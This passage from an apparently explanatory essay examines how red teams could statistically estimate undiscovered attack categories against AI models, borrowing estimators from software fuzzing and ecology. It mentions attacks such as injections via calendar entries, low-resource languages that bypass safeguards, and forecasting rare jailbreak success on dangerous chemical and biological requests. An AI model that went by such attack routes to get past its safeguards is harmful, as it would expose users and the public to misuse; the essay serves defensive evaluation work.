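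Testers also learn from their results. Most modern fuzzers do too, by keeping promising inputs and modifying them, so they become more likely to find a given fault over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially understate the chance that these fuzzers will find something new. An engineer who relied on those estimators might stop testing when reaching an acceptable level of risk would still require a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Similarly, a red teamer who discovers that the office assistant trusts calendar entries may quickly find several attacks that earlier testers had almost no chance of finding.

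A fixed correction is unlikely to solve this, because studies of fuzzing report errors in both directions. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier evaluations, estimators tended to underestimate how much of a program a fuzzer can reach. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), by the same group, reports that existing methods often overestimate it. The group also fitted six statistical distributions to results from seven programs, and the best-fitting one gave no more accurate estimates than methods that assume no particular distribution. Estimates will probably be even less reliable for a few hundred people attacking a chatbot than for programs, which researchers can run millions of times.

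Estimation is also difficult because one attack can belong to several categories. In the Gray Swan contest, the average attempt combined four strategies. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which one unusual run of a program reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. Good-Turing counts every piece separately, so it gives a "probability" of more than 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain something seen only once. In tests on real software, this reduced the median error to a fifth of Good-Turing's. If the office assistant's 12 rare categories all appeared in seven attacks, the estimate would be 0.7% rather than 1.2%.

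### Errors in sorting and judging

Splitting or merging categories changes these estimates. If testers sorted the 1,000 attacks into six broad categories, each would probably contain many attacks, and both formulas would give an estimate of zero missing categories. If they used 100 narrow categories, of which 45 occurred once and 15 twice, the estimated chance that the next attack belongs to a new category would be 4.5%, and the estimated total would be at least 167 categories. Both results are valid, but each applies only to the list of categories used to calculate it.

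Inconsistent category names inflate the estimate when teams compare lists. If two of the 18 shared categories appeared under different names, the teams would count only 16 as shared, and the estimated total would rise from 40 to 45. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of links within a computer-checked proof, describes the equivalent problem in ecology. Errors in reading an animal's DNA create "ghost" individuals that nobody ever catches again, so the estimated population is too large.

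A judge's mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose five of the 12 categories that occurred once came from harmless replies that the judge wrongly counted as successes. Without them, the testers have found 35 categories, and Chao's formula gives a total of about 39. Five errors among 1,000 judgments would have raised the estimated number of missing categories from about four to 12. Evaluators should therefore check by hand every category that occurs once or twice, even if they only sample the rest.

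Published catalogues are a poor source for these estimates because their compilers often remove the rare categories. PIAtlas requires three independent sources for each class, which excludes classes seen only once or twice. On the Gray Swan contest's final list of 27 strategies, even emotional appeals had about 18 successes. Applying Good-Turing to that list would probably give an estimate of no missing strategies, but only because the organisers had already merged the rare ones into larger groups.

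### Ordinary users and attackers

Good-Turing has a more natural use in deciding whether to release software. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, treat each test user's encounter with a defect as a draw. They show that the share of encounters with defects seen only once is, on average, at least as high as the chance of meeting an undiscovered defect. If 1,000 encounters included 12 defects that occurred once, the bound would again be 1.2%. To express the result as a share of all users, the developer would also need to count the users who encountered no defects.

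The estimate is slightly too high on average, but it can be too low in any one sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer who wants a safe upper limit therefore has to add a margin for chance.

The method also needs records of users' encounters with defects, such as automatic crash reports. An archive of bug reports is unsuitable because people usually file a defect once, however many users it affects. Incident databases have the same weakness. The bound also doesn't measure harm, since it counts a crash and a cosmetic glitch equally.

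The result applies to ordinary users because they don't go looking for undiscovered defects. If one user in 10,000 writes to the office assistant in a language that breaks its safeguards, the defect affects few people. But an attacker who learns of the defect can use that language every time. The 1.2% would then no longer apply, since every attempt could belong to the category the testers missed.

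This reasoning also undermines the bound's coverage of hidden defects. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a defect can hide others, because users can't reach the code behind it until somebody fixes it. The hidden defects can't affect more users than reach the first one, so the bound covers them too. But attackers who get past the first obstacle will deliberately explore whatever is behind it.

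Even when attackers choose at random, an estimate covers only the attacks testers could have tried. Böhme notes that his statistical claims apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. A red team that types English text into a chat window could estimate how many more attacks of that kind it would find, but not how many would work through images or in Zulu. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's members, its instructions and the model's access to tools can all affect which risks the team covers.

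### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers have made more progress in forecasting rare failures within a known kind of attack. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start from the fact that a request the model almost always refuses may occasionally work. They measure each request's chance of success, *p*, and use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set of requests. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln *p* for the most successful request by roughly the same factor.

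Suppose the best of 100 requests succeeds 0.01% of the time and the best of 1,000 succeeds 0.1% of the time. If *p* is the success rate, −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, the best of 10,000 should succeed about 0.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 2%. A developer could use this extrapolation to anticipate a serious failure that testing has not yet produced.

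The team tested this with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. In 86% of cases, forecasts from 900 requests came within a factor of ten of the true highest chance among 90,000 requests. Across all the sample sizes in the main misuse test, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. This accuracy is useful for such a long extrapolation, but an AI model wrote all the requests for each substance from the same kind of instruction. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt or other changes in the kinds of request, so their forecasts don't cover new attack categories.

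*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts that have produced no failures so far by how likely they seem to fail in further trials, so that evaluators can focus their trials on the top-ranked ones. This method also finds hidden failures among existing prompts rather than new mechanisms.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a test without failures provides. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the chance that it passes 299 independent prompts is less than 5%, so a clean result is good evidence that the failure rate is lower. If the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean results would be less than twice as likely at half that rate. The same arithmetic applies to a search for new categories. A team that finds a certain category once in 1,000 attempts on average needs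 about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it.

Skilled testers can do much better than random sampling. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark on which unsafe models fail once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones half as often. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would give no information about which kind was being tested. To interpret a search that found no new categories, evaluators therefore need to know how often the same team finds one that exists. They could measure this by giving the team a model with a planted weakness.

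Other researchers have applied species estimates to language models. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could have, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems models have learned. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) proposes new estimators for small samples and tests them on a model's answers. None of these papers estimates the number of unseen attack categories, and no published red-teaming exercise appears to have done so. For instance, the six measures that Wei and colleagues report for their automated search include no estimate of what the search missed.

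### What an exercise would have to record

An exercise designed for such an estimate would need more detailed records than a list of successful attacks.

| Record | Use in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Every attempt and its outcome | Separates categories that failed from those nobody tried |
| Every category that applies, from a list fixed in advance | Makes counts of rare categories comparable |
| The person or team responsible | Allows counting by finder as well as by attack |
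| Attacks and notes that each person had already seen | Separates independent discoveries from copies |
| Time, model version, access and budget | Shows when the conditions changed |

The organisers could give at least four teams the same model, instructions and budget, and forbid contact between them until the exercise ends. Someone who doesn't know which team wrote each attack would then sort the attacks into categories. When attacks fit no existing category, each new mechanism would need its own label, because grouping them all under "other" would make several rare categories look like one common one.

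For each pair of teams, the organisers could publish how many categories only the first team found, how many only the second found, and how many both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists these three counts as necessary. The organisers could also publish how many categories occurred once or twice. None of these numbers would help an attacker. The British and American government institutes already have the full data from Gray Swan's 2026 contest, so they could try counting its strategies by contestant, starting from the original clusters rather than the final 27.

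The organisers could test their estimate by using the first half of the exercise to predict the second. If they predicted from the first 1,000 successful attacks that the next 1,000 would include about eight new categories, but found 25, the teams' attacks did not fit the estimate's assumptions. A correct prediction would support the estimate of what the same teams would find with more time, but not of what an attacker with different skills would find.
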